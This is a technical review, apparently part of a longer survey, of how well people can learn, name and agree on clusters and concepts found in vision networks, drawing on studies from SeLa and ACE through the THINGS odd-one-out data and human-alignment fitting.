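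Laina and colleagues call a cluster learnable if people can pick out new members after seeing examples. People can succeed at this in different ways. One SeLa cluster consists of babies, a concept people already know. In other clusters, the pictures seem to share a felt-like material or a black circle. People can probably learn to spot black circles within a few pictures, but few would sort their own photographs that way. A participant could also choose the picture that most resembles one of the ten examples, without forming any idea of the whole group.

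All three would produce a high score, so the test measures whether people can follow a network's grouping, not whether they would have made it themselves. Varying the number of examples would help distinguish the three, since people who already have a concept should need only one or two pictures to recognise it.

People can also choose correctly in two-choice tests without having learned anything about the group. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used a different test that included counterexamples, and people scored 60.0% and 53.6% for two networks even when the example pictures carried almost no information. Laina and colleagues showed no counterexamples, which makes it harder to answer by elimination.

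### Putting the clusters into words

A cluster is describable if a short text can replace the ten pictures. For most clusters, descriptions written by people worked nearly as well as the pictures. In the lowest band, descriptions worked better than pictures for SeLa (84.2% against 71.8%) but worse for MoCo (78.3% against 89.8%). People can learn what to look for from a phrase such as "low quality photo", but may not be able to work it out from ten blurry pictures of unrelated things.

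ImageNet's own category names scored 95.6%, compared with 99.0% for pictures from the same categories. The 20 names included "admiral" and "monarch", which are butterflies in ImageNet, but some people may have thought they meant a naval officer and a ruler.

The researchers also generated descriptions automatically. A captioning network described every picture, and a program chose the caption most similar in meaning to the others in the cluster and least similar to those outside it. People scored between 79% and 99% with these captions. But the 3,000 SeLa clusters received only 2,136 different captions. 21 clusters shared "dogs playing in the grass", so people can't tell from the caption which of those clusters a picture of a dog belongs to.

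Both networks tended to group dogs by fur, colour, setting, activity and pose instead of breed. There are many dog clusters partly because the dataset contains many pictures of dogs. If dogs make up about 12% of the pictures and SeLa's clusters must be equal in size, roughly 360 of them have to be dog clusters.

### Groups without an ImageNet label

Clusters with purity between 0.5 and 0.8 were nearly as learnable as the purest ones, although their pictures had many different labels. For example, ImageNet has no label for babies, and the most common label in the baby cluster is "bassinet". Judged only by ImageNet's labels, the cluster would be a mediocre match for bassinets, but people see at once what its pictures have in common.

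Clusters can also draw finer distinctions than the labels do. SeLa separated beach volleyball from indoor volleyball, and portraits of snow leopards from full-body views. Purity can't detect such distinctions because it only penalises clusters for mixing labels. A cluster that contains only beach volleyball scores 1 if every picture has the label "volleyball".

### Why two networks might agree

Laina and colleagues also compared whole clusterings by adjusted mutual information, reported out of 100. SeLa's clusters scored 40.7 against ImageNet's labels and MoCo's scored 37.3, but the two sets of clusters scored 44.0 against each other. This suggests that the networks have something in common beyond what the labels capture, because otherwise their clusters could not share more information with each other than with the labels.

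The comparison isn't quite fair, because ImageNet has 1,000 groups and each network has 3,000. Even a clustering that perfectly subdivided ImageNet's categories would score only a little above 90 against them. An appendix gives a better comparison, with MoCo's pictures grouped into 1,000 clusters. SeLa then scores 46.4 against MoCo and still 40.7 against ImageNet. But on the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of pictures that both groupings keep together and corrects for chance, SeLa is closer to ImageNet (8.3) than to MoCo (6.8).

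If they do share an alternative grouping, it could come from their similar architectures, photographs or training methods. The architecture alone is an unlikely source. Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, clustered 26 image datasets and found that clusters from untrained networks, including a ResNet-50, barely matched the labels. They did not compare individual clusters from untrained and trained networks, so the architecture could still contribute to groupings that the labels miss.

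The photographs probably matter more, because in ImageNet certain backgrounds go with certain objects. Lowe and colleagues used altered images that placed objects on either a background from their own category or a random background. For three self-supervised ResNet-50 networks, random backgrounds lowered the match between clusters and object labels by 12 to 18 points, compared with 11 for a network trained on labels. Two networks that both rely partly on backgrounds will group images similarly for that reason.

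But networks with the same architecture, trained on the same photographs, can also produce very different clusters. Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023), in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, rendered scenes whose objects vary independently in shape, texture, colour and number, with ten values of each, so the pictures can be grouped in four equally valid ways. They ran k-means on the representations from two transformer networks trained on ImageNet without labels. DINO, which learns to match altered copies of a picture, gave clusters that agreed with shape for 86.2% of pictures and with colour for 11.5%, about chance. MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, gave clusters that agreed with shape for 13.5% and with colour for 64.7%.

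The training task is the obvious explanation. A network trained to match copies of an image with different colours gains little from encoding colour, while one trained to fill in missing pixels needs it. SeLa and MoCo both train on altered copies, so they may agree because researchers trained both to ignore the same changes. Although this training uses no labels, a person still decided that a picture of a dog with its colours shifted should count as the same picture.

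Other results also suggest that the training objective matters, though less clearly. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets and measured whether pairs of models that are similar on one dataset are also similar on another. The training objective affected this consistency more than architecture or size did, but objective and training data overlapped heavily. The correlation between datasets averaged 0.76, so a comparison of SeLa and MoCo on ImageNet alone may not hold for other images.

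Networks can also produce groups that cut across object labels without learning to match altered copies of images. *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) describes a network trained only to remove noise from images. Its k-means clusters group athletes with dogs on grass, and various sea creatures against blue backgrounds, which suggests that some of these groupings follow regularities in the photographs.

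To separate the causes, researchers could train networks that differ in one respect at a time. They could train MoCo on two sets of photographs with no overlap, then on one set with different architectures, and then with and without the colour changes. They would then cluster photographs that none of the networks had seen. If the networks still agreed beyond the labels, that would be good reason to think that the pictures themselves support the grouping. Researchers would also need to have people sort the same photographs, without seeing the clusters, to find out whether people group them the same way.

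An easier check would be to take all the pictures with one label, such as "volleyball", and see whether the existing SeLa and MoCo clusters divide them in the same way. Because these pictures all have the same label, the label could not explain any agreement.

### Predicting clusters from labels

Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, replaced the human participants with an automatic test. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a picture's label from its representation. Their reverse probe instead predicted a picture's cluster from its labels. Besides ImageNet's labels, it used labels for objects, scenes, materials and textures, mostly supplied by other trained classifiers.

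Reversing the probe helps detect combinations of attributes. A network might group red squares in one cluster even if a simple classifier can't separate red from blue using its representations. The usual probe would miss colour, but the reverse probe would show that "red" and "square" together predict the cluster.

The researchers divided each network's representations into 1,000 clusters. Given all the labels, the probe picked the right cluster for 34% of pictures with the first version of MoCo, 41% with SeLa, 60% with MoCo's third version and 73% with DINO using a transformer. For networks trained on ImageNet's labels, it reached 76% with a ResNet-50 and 92% with a transformer.

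Adding labels for scenes or materials to ImageNet's labels improved the match with the clusters most for older networks. For the first version of MoCo, ImageNet's labels alone had a normalised mutual information of 47.7 with the clusters, and adding either scenes or materials raised this by 2.9. For the third version, the figure for ImageNet's labels alone was 67.7, and neither addition raised it by more than 0.3. Newer networks seem to group images more closely by ImageNet's categories, even though they weren't trained on the labels. Selection could explain part of this, because researchers usually rank self-supervised methods by how well a simple classifier can recover ImageNet's labels from their features, and they do less work on methods that score badly.

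The extra labels also explained differences between clusters that ImageNet labels don't capture. Two clusters from the second version of MoCo both contained French horns, and the probe could tell them apart much better once it had labels such as "person". But the probe can only find concepts covered by its labels. If no label covers motion blur, a cluster that people would recognise by its blur could look uninterpretable. People might still not understand a cluster that the labels predict well.

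### Clusters from newer networks

As with earlier clusters, the roughly 1,000 produced by *SiamMM* (2025), a self-supervised method, largely follow ImageNet's labels but also separate pictures by other visual properties, including texture and background. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) compared clusters with the broad categories in THINGS, another collection of labelled object pictures. Networks trained by contrast, as MoCo is, matched these categories about as well as supervised networks and far better than untrained ones, while MAE did poorly.

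Broad categories are easier to recover than narrow ones. When Lowe and colleagues used networks trained only on ImageNet to cluster pictures of 10,000 plant and animal species, the clusters captured much of the information in labels such as kingdom and class, but at most 10% of that in the species labels.

DINOv3, a newer network, did much better on an easier problem. In *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026) used it to cluster wildlife-camera pictures of 30 bird and 30 mammal species, cropped to the animal. The clustering algorithm set the number of clusters itself, at about 33 for the birds and 37 for the mammals. The clusters scored 0.943 for agreement with species, where 1 means an exact match. Some of the errors, such as mixing wolves with jackals, are ones that people might make.

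Markoff and colleagues then split the species into much smaller groups of pictures. One researcher looked through 643 of these groups and found a visible property shared by all or nearly all the pictures in 46% of them. The property was biological, such as age, sex or fur colour, in 26% of the 643 groups, and concerned the camera or the scene in 20%. Wolves in snow formed a separate group in all ten random samples of the pictures. Because only one person looked for these properties, and did so after the groups were formed, nobody knows how often other people would have found the same ones or whether they could have picked out new pictures that belonged in each group.

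## Five people name what a bird classifier looks at

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) studied how far people agree on such groups by having five people separately group and name the same highlighted regions in bird photographs. The regions showed which parts of each photograph a classifier relied on to recognise the species.

Unlike SeLa and MoCo, this classifier learned from labels naming 200 species. The grouping step was unsupervised because nobody labelled beaks or wings, but learning to tell species apart had already shaped the classifier's representations.

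### From 4,096 units to a few regions

The classifier had a late layer of 4,096 units, far too many for people to inspect. For each of 12 species, the researchers trained a small extra network to compress these units into five features. A weighted sum of the five features reproduced the classifier's score for that species. Accuracy stayed the same for 11 species and rose slightly for the other.

For each photograph, they kept the smallest set of features that supplied at least 90% of the positive evidence. For example, if the five features contribute 6, 3.2, 0.5, 0.3 and −2 to the score, the positive evidence is 10 and the first two features supply 9.2, so only those two are kept. They kept an average of 1.2 to 2.9 features per photograph, depending on the species. Another algorithm then traced each of these features back to the pixels that activated it and drew a heat map over the bird.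 This produced about 1,500 highlighted regions, between 73 and 170 per species.

The annotators saw all the regions for a species together, without knowing which feature each came from. They could make as many groups as they liked and leave regions out. The researchers later removed groups that covered fewer than three pictures.

For most species, 20% to 40% of regions went unnamed. The annotators largely agreed on which ones. Most often all five named a region, and the next most common outcome was that none did. Some of the unnamed regions lay on the background or at the edge of the photograph. Others made sense to the annotators but had too few similar regions to form a group. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues think that many of the features behind the unnamed regions were too weak to produce a clear map. These features still affected the classifier's score, so it relied partly on features that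 the annotators did not name.

The named groups didn't line up well with the five features either. If we assign each group to the feature that most of its regions came from, the assignment is right for 71% of named regions, averaged over species and annotators. If we give each feature its most common name, the name is right for only 57%, so a single feature may highlight the wing in one photograph and the eye in another. The overall averages printed in the paper are lower, but they don't match its figures for individual species.

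### Matching two people's groups

To compare two annotators, the researchers ignored the names at first and counted how many regions each pair of groups had in common. Suppose two people have both named the same 20 regions. One used the groups in the rows of this table, and the other used those in the columns:

| | "eye" | "beak" | "body" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "head" | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| "wing" | 0 | 1 | 6 |
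| "tail" | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If each group can have only one partner, the best matching pairs "head" with "eye" and "body" with "wing", which covers 12 of the 20 regions, or 60%. If a group can match several of the other person's groups, "head" matches both "eye" and "beak", and "body" matches both "wing" and "tail", which covers 18 regions, or 90%. The increase comes from regions where the two people chose different levels of detail, and only the remaining two regions are outright disagreements.

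In the real data, one-to-one matching covered 78% of the regions that both annotators named, and the looser matching covered 91%. One-to-one agreement ranged from 52% for one pair of annotators on one species to 100% for others.

These percentages are hard to interpret because both methods pick the matching that gives the highest score. If two people each make two groups, one-to-one agreement can't fall below 50%, because one of the two ways to pair the groups always covers at least half of the regions. Chance agreement can be even higher when the groups are unequal. If both people put a random 80% of regions in one group and the rest in another, they will agree on about 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). The looser matching always scores at least as high as the share of regions in either person's largest group, because that group can match everything it overlaps with.

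One annotator's names for the black-capped vireo show how large the effect can be. The annotator used "eye" 46 times, "head" three times and "wing" twice, counting each name once per photograph. If another person had made groups of the same sizes at random, the two would have agreed on about 82% of regions. The actual average agreement for this species was 86%. For the crested auklet, the same annotator used five names more evenly. Random grouping would have given 28% agreement there, compared with an actual average of 82%.

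Corrected for chance, as in Krippendorff's alpha, agreement would be about 0.2 for the vireo and 0.75 for the auklet. These figures are rough because other annotators may have made groups of different sizes, but they suggest that people agreed strongly about the auklet and hardly better than chance about the vireo.

### Same region, different name

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues then checked whether matched groups had compatible names. With one-to-one matching, the names were equivalent (such as "beak" and "nose") for 57% of the matched regions. When they also accepted names where one includes the other, such as "open wing" and "wing", the figure rose to 98%. Among regions that both people had named, two people used matching groups with equivalent names only about 44% of the time, based on multiplying the averages (0.78 × 0.57).

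The 98% is on the high side because some names were compounds. "Wing and eye", for example, is compatible with both "wing" and "eye", although those two aren't compatible with each other. Even so, few of the differences in naming seem to reflect different ideas about birds. People mostly disagreed about how finely to divide a bird and whether to name only the brightest spot on the heat map or everything it covered.

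When people agree on a name, they are mostly agreeing on which part of the bird the heat map highlights. As with the aeroplane detector that Räz discusses, a feature that highlights a vireo's eye could be responding to something else, such as the white markings around it. Because birds' parts have familiar names, people might agree on "eye" and "wing" for any heat map with bright spots on a bird. The study didn't ask people to name maps from an untrained network, which would have tested this.

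### Letting k-means do the grouping

People formed the groups in the bird study. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) automated this step with a method called ACE, which looks for the visual concepts that a classifier uses to recognise one class, such as police vans. ACE starts with 50 photographs of the class and divides each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. This produces about 7,250 segments.

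ACE resizes every segment and runs it through the classifier, here Inception-V3 trained on ImageNet's labels. It sorts the representations from a late layer into 25 clusters with k-means. It then keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's mean (at most 1,000 of the original 7,250) and discards clusters that come from only a few photographs. To estimate how much each cluster matters to the class, it shifts the representations of the class's photographs slightly in the cluster's direction and counts how many then get a higher score for that class.

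About 30 people tested the results. In the first test, they picked the image that didn't belong from sets of six. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. In the second test, they chose between four segments from one cluster and four random segments from the same class, and picked the cluster 95.6% of the time.

These high scores are less impressive than they look because people saw only the most typical segments of each cluster, after ACE had removed those far from the mean. The odd image was also meant to be conceptually different from the rest. Laina and colleagues' participants also did well on that kind of question, but much worse when the wrong answer came from a neighbouring cluster.

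People agreed much less when asked to describe each cluster in one word. On average 56% gave the most common word or a synonym, and 77% gave one of the two most common. If every question had followed these averages, two people picked at random would have used the same word 36% to 40% of the time. In one example, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". As with the birds, people seem to have noticed the same thing and described it at different levels of detail.

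The classifier's divisions could also be finer than people's. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three separate concepts, all with high importance scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents the three differently. K-means may instead have split one broad group because it has to fill 25 clusters.

Some clusters matched a human concept but reflected the dataset. The most important concept for recognising basketball was the players' jerseys, not the ball. People easily recognise a jersey, but few would define basketball by it. The researchers found jerseys in 48 of the 50 ImageNet basketball photographs they checked, so jerseys were a reliable cue for the classifier on those photographs.

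### The same classifier with different photographs

ACE couldn't have found jerseys if it had searched photographs of children playing basketball in ordinary clothes, even with the same classifier. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of photographs matters. They examined one classifier of scenes, such as bedrooms and cornfields, using two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal.

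One method names a unit after the labelled concept that best matches the image regions where the unit is active. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names depending on whether the method used ADE20k or Pascal. One unit was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Another method predicts the classifier's answer from the objects in a picture. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with ADE20k, but by playthings and roads with Pascal.

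For 32 concepts in each collection, the researchers also looked for the direction in the classifier's representation that best separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. The directions separated the pictures well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 would mean that they were identical. The classifier may still represent a concept such as ceiling in only one way, because many different directions can separate the same pictures. Finding a direction that works on one set of pictures therefore isn't enough to identify how the classifier represents the concept.

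All these methods start from labelled concepts, so the results don't directly measure how unstable ACE is. But ACE's clusters also depend on the photographs it receives, and it uses only 50 per class. A fair test would be to run it on several separate sets of 50 photographs and check how many clusters recur.

### Later studies with annotators

All three studies are dated because they used small convolutional networks, which researchers have largely replaced with bigger, more capable ones. Researchers have also moved on to naming word clusters and the latents of sparse autoencoders, but several still ask people about image classifiers, often one unit at a time.

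Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) collected the largest set of descriptions for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. For each of about 20,000 units in seven vision networks, four of them classifiers, they showed three people the 15 pictures that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. For one unit, people wrote "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs".

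Agreement between descriptions was low for every network, at 0.17 to 0.27 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the wording of two texts. It was 0.23 for DINO, the only one of the seven networks trained by self-supervision to represent images, so people didn't consistently agree more about units from label-trained classifiers.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) used the single word "depictions" as a baseline for these descriptions. It covered 103 units from one classifier, chosen because at least two of the three descriptions of each unit were fairly similar. On one measure of similarity, two people's descriptions of the same unit scored 0.12 with each other, but "depictions" scored 0.25 with them. On another measure, both scores were about 0.79. A measure that rewards such an empty description is a poor one,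 so the low scores may exaggerate how much people disagreed.

Carelessness can look like disagreement too. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that online workers made errors on about 13% of pictures even for clear concepts such as lizards. If ten of 1,000 pictures contain a lizard, someone with that error rate will mark about nine of them and about 129 pictures without one.

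Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether names fit a unit's activity in general, not just on the pictures that activate it most. They had people mark which pictures contained the named concept, then estimated how well the marks correlated with the unit's activity across the whole dataset. The best of the five naming methods had an average correlation of only 0.19. Some of the shortfall comes from errors in the marking, but a name that suits a unit's strongest examples can still be a bad description of its activity overall. ACE's naming test could have the same weakness, because people saw only segments close to the centre of each cluster.

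How much people agree depends on what they are describing. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) found more similar descriptions when the pictures contained a few prominent objects. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined the attribute labels that come with the photographs Hamidi-Haines and colleagues used. Labels for individual photographs matched those for the whole species much less often for fine details, such as tail shape, than for overall colour or size. This is partly because some details aren't visible in every photograph.

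Newer methods build concepts into the classifier instead of searching for them afterwards. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on class labels and let them learn their own intermediate concepts. They gave 72 people intruder and naming tasks much like those used for ACE, and report that the classifiers' concepts were easier to interpret than those of earlier methods.

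*Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (Eschner, Kramml and colleagues, 2026) examines how people organise images that no network has already grouped. Twenty people explored 100 generated images of people at work. They could move the images around on a large touch table and note down concepts on a laptop. They rarely sorted the images into meaningful groups on the table, and instead listed different kinds of attributes, several of which could apply to the same image. The annotators in the bird study had to put each region in a single group, which may explain why some resorted to names like "wing and eye".

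## Image networks and human odd-one-out choices

People judged the similarity of objects in the THINGS photograph collection without seeing any network's groups. The collection covers 1,854 objects with common English names, such as cats, knives and candelabras. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million judgements from 12,340 people. For each judgement, a person saw photographs of three different objects and picked the odd one out, the object least like the other two.

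The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. The judgements cover fewer than one in 200 of these, and most of the covered triplets were answered only once. To fill the gaps, Hebart and colleagues gave every object a short list of non-negative numbers, chosen so that people tend to pair objects with similar lists. They needed 66 numbers per object, each a position on one dimension. Many of the dimensions are easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "colourful", and all 66 together predict about 64% of the answers left out of the fitting.

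The task doesn't specify in what respect to compare the objects. The third object supplies some context, and because each pair appears with many different third objects, the data average over contexts. They also average over a particular population. According to *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, the participants were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with a mean age of about 37 among those who reported their age. The objects were chosen because they have names, which may also have encouraged participants to judge by kind instead of by appearance.

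### The best possible score

Random guessing would match 33.3% of answers. The highest possible score is well below 100%, because people disagree. Most people would presumably pick the candelabra from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious odd one out. Suppose 25 people see the second triplet, and 15 pick the knife, 7 the table and 3 the candelabra. A predictor has to give one answer for the triplet, so the best it can do is pick the knife and match 15 of the 25 people, or 60%.

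The noise ceiling is the average of these best scores over many triplets. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) uses a ceiling of 67.22%, based on 1,000 random triplets with 25 answers each. A network that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between chance and the ceiling.

A ceiling can come out too high if the same answers are used both to find the most common answer and to measure its share. Even if all 25 people guessed, the most common answer would get about 43% on average, not 33%. Avitan and Golan avoided this problem by comparing each person's answer with the most common answer among 29 other people (*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, 2025). The answers matched 67.8% of the time, so the bias is probably small.

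The ceiling also applies only to predictions made without information about who is answering. When Hebart and colleagues showed people the same triplet twice, the ceiling for predicting a person's choice from their own earlier answer was 86.34%. This figure is probably a little high, since the repeat came after only 16 to 20 other triplets and people may have remembered their choice. Even so, much of the disagreement seems to come from stable differences between people, as in Marti and colleagues' study of animals.

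### How a network picks the odd one out

A network that represents pictures as vectors has no odd-one-out task to perform, so researchers derive its choice from its representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of each pair in a triplet:

cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The picture outside the pair with the highest similarity counted as the network's odd one out. For example, if a network gives the cat and dog a similarity of 0.8 and both other pairs less than 0.3, its odd one out is the candelabra.

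The researchers compared these choices with 1.46 million human answers, an earlier part of the THINGS data. Networks that were better at recognising ImageNet's categories were hardly any better at matching people. The correlation was 0.099, so ImageNet accuracy accounted for about 1% of the variation in scores. ImageNet accuracy predicted scores well on triplets built from the broad categories of another labelled dataset. Better classifiers were evidently better at separating labelled categories without being much closer to how people compare objects.

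The training objective affected the scores much more than the architecture did. ResNet-50 networks with different objectives got substantially different scores, while networks with different architectures and the same objective scored about the same, even when their ImageNet accuracy varied a lot. Network size made no visible difference. The photographs were also the same, so the comparison comes close to isolating the task's influence.

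The training objective also mattered among self-supervised networks. SimCLR and MoCo v2, which learn to place copies of one picture close together and different pictures far apart, matched people better than three networks that learn only to place copies close together, although those three were more accurate on ImageNet. Networks trained to solve jigsaws of a picture or to detect how far it had been rotated matched people worst.

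Training data also had a large effect, though it is harder to isolate. After the researchers adjusted the representations as described below, the best matches came from networks trained on pictures with captions and from one trained on JFT-3B, a huge private Google dataset. Without the adjustment, the order was less consistent. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) reports unadjusted scores for two versions of CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with their captions. The smaller version scored 52.78% and the larger 46.71%, although both learned from the same data. Networks that learn from captions also differ from ImageNet classifiers in both data and objective, so these comparisons can't show which of the two helps.

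Researchers created the EcoSet image collection partly to bring networks closer to human perception. But networks trained on its more natural data matched people less well than networks trained on ImageNet did.

### Concepts the networks miss

An overall score doesn't show which human concepts a network lacks. To find out, the 2022 study used VICE, a method that explains people's choices with 45 dimensions, much like Hebart and colleagues' 66. The researchers kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly, so that a score of 100% was possible, and sorted them by the dimension that best explained why people had paired two of the objects.

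Concepts related to animals and food were easy to recover from the networks' representations. Royal objects and sports equipment were much harder, especially for networks trained on ImageNet. One plausible reason is that a crown and a throne, or a racket and a football, don't look much alike. People pair them because of how they are used, which is more likely to be clear from captions than from pictures.

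Measurement noise could explain part of the difference. The royal and sports dimensions explain fewer human choices than the animal and food dimensions do, so VICE has less evidence for estimating them. In general, the less important a dimension was to people, the worse the researchers could predict it from a network. But noise can't explain all of the difference. On sports triplets where VICE predicted that people would agree strongly, ImageNet networks still made many errors, while the networks trained on captions or JFT-3B made almost none.

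### Giving the network human weights

A network can encode everything people use to compare objects and still make different choices, because it weights the information differently. The four coloured shapes from the first section show how. Their coordinates were ±1 for colour and ±0.5 for shape. For a red square, a red circle and a blue square, the similarities (here plain dot products) are:

- red square and red circle: 1 − 0.25 = 0.75
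- red square and blue square: −1 + 0.25 = −0.75
- red circle and blue square: −1 − 0.25 = −1.25

The two red objects are the closest pair, so the blue square is the odd one out. If we multiply the shape coordinate by four, the three values become −3, 3 and −5. Now the two squares are the closest pair, so the red circle is the odd one out. Someone who judges by shape would agree with the stretched network on this triplet and disagree with the original network.

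Muttenthaler and colleagues learned this kind of stretching from human answers. They multiplied every representation x by a square table of numbers, W, which can stretch, shrink and mix the network's dimensions. The similarity of pictures i and j becomes Sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ), and the predicted probability that people will pair a and b, leaving out c, is

p(a, b) = exp(Sₐb) / [exp(Sₐb) + exp(Sₐc) + exp(Sbc)]

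They chose W to maximize the probability of people's answers, with a penalty on large entries, and tested it on objects left out of the fitting.

This raised the larger CLIP network's score in the 2023 study from 46.71% to 60.13%, or from about 39% of the way between guessing and the ceiling to about 79%. In the 2022 study, all the networks trained on captions or JFT-3B ended up between 60% and 61.5%. Their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures, so collecting more pictures seems unlikely to close the remaining gap.

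The learned weights also generalised to two other studies, in which people had arranged different pictures on a screen with similar ones close together. The correlation between the larger CLIP network's similarities and these arrangements (by RSA) rose from 0.36 to 0.64 in one study and from 0.36 to 0.73 in the other, although W was learned without either set of judgements.

### Was the human similarity already there?

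The fit can only use information that the network encodes. If a network gave every square and circle the same shape coordinate, multiplying by W could not separate them by shape. Success on new objects and in new experiments therefore shows that the distinctions people use were present in the representation. But the weights on those distinctions came from the fit, which used people's answers to set every adjustable number in W, about 590,000 of them for a network with 768 dimensions.

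In the 2023 study, only 12.2% of 50,000 ImageNet pictures kept the same nearest neighbour (the most similar other picture) after the transformation with the plain version of W. The network also became worse at learning new categories from five examples each, with average accuracy falling from 67.7% to 47.6%.

They then added a penalty for disturbing the similarities between close neighbours. The network trained with this penalty preserved the nearest neighbour of 76.3% of pictures and matched human choices about as well as the version without it (60.05% against 60.13%). Accuracy with five examples rose to 69.9%. So the network could match people's choices while keeping its fine distinctions. Most of the change was in how it arranged broad kinds of object. For example, it moved food closer to drink.

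Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that CLIP must already have represented the concepts behind the human arrangement, because a small set of objects was enough to bring that arrangement out. As a check, they fitted the transformation to false answers that always differed from the human choice. The representations either stayed the same or became much worse for other tasks, which is good evidence that the method can't impose an arbitrary pattern without damaging the representations. For networks trained on ImageNet, even the gentler transformation brought no consistent benefit, and the researchers suspect that these networks lack some of the concepts.

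The unadjusted scores matter most for concept discovery because clustering algorithms and sparse autoencoders usually work on a network's original representations, with the network's own weighting. Those representations may contain a distinction that people care about but give it too little weight to affect the clusters.

### Fitting can pick the wrong network

Researchers often use fitted scores to decide which network is most like people. Avitan and Golan tested whether this works by simulating experiments in which they knew the right answer. They fitted 20 networks to the THINGS data and adjusted each so that its answers were about as variable as people's. They then used one network to generate artificial "human" answers, fitted all 20 networks to those answers from scratch, and checked which one predicted new answers best. If the procedure works, the best predictor should be the network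 that generated the answers.

With a few thousand triplets, it won less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. With 100,000, which is large for a psychology experiment, it won less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it won less than 80% of the time. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. Identifying only the type of training objective (supervised, unsupervised or based on captions) is easier, but the winner had the right type only 73.7% of the time.

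The errors were systematic, and one version of CLIP often won when another network had generated the answers. Avitan and Golan traced this to the way fitting changes the distances between objects. Fitting moved all 20 networks towards the arrangement of VICE, which comes directly from human choices. Networks that started far from it changed most, and other networks often predicted their new answers better than they did themselves.

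A network's fitted score is therefore weak evidence that its own notion of similarity matches the human one. With the most flexible fit to the real data, several networks came close to the ceiling and none was significantly better than all the others. Fitting fewer weights, or none, made it easier to identify the right network but made the predictions much worse. The exact percentages depend on which 20 networks are compared. Identification is also harder in real experiments, because the human brain isn't one of the candidates.

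Avitan and Golan's result weakens comparisons between fitted networks more than it weakens the earlier claim that the networks contain distinctions that people make. It does not undermine the main findings of the 2022 study, because the researchers found an effect of the objective, and none of size, in the unadjusted representations.

### Human and network dimensions

Two systems can agree on many triplets for different reasons. To look for those reasons in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) generated 20 million odd-one-out choices from VGG-16, an older classifier trained on ImageNet, and applied VICE to these and to the 4.7 million human answers. Because the method was the same, differences between the results should come from the choices.

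The method found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The human and network similarities had an overall correlation of 0.55. When each human dimension was paired with the network dimension most like it, the correlations reached 0.80 for the best pairs and declined gradually across the rest.

Some human and network dimensions had similar names, including semantic ones such as food and fire, and visual ones such as white, round and transparent. But two raters who didn't know where each dimension came from classed most human dimensions as semantic. They classed many more of the network's dimensions than of the human ones as visual or mixed. A typical mixed dimension combined "green" with "organic". The raters agreed on 82% of dimensions, and an analysis based on text gave a similar result.

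Even dimensions that seem to match can differ in detail. The animal dimension from human choices was high for animals in general, while the corresponding network dimension was low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and various natural objects. The photographs seem to have influenced this, since cages and mesh often surround animals in pictures, though Mahner and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Similarly, the network's "string" dimension also included thin, curved things that weren't string.

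The researchers could see the mismatches only by comparing the network's dimensions with the human ones. They applied three standard methods of explaining a dimension to the network: highlighting the relevant parts of a picture, generating pictures that score highly, and changing the colour, shape or background. All three supported the names that people had given the network's dimensions.

VGG-16 is an old network, but the four other networks the researchers tested also had more visual and mixed dimensions than people did. The difference was smaller but still present for CLIP, which learned from captions, so captions may help. People may rely more on visual properties in other tasks. Recognising an object at a glance, for example, may need less knowledge than deciding which of three objects doesn't belong.

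VICE needs odd-one-out choices, which many datasets lack. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, start from any table of similarities S and look for a table W with no negative entries such that

S ≈ WWᵀ

Each row of W describes one item, and each column is a dimension. (This W is unrelated to the transformation above.) The method can handle tables with missing entries and sets the number of dimensions by checking how well it predicts similarities left out of the fitting.

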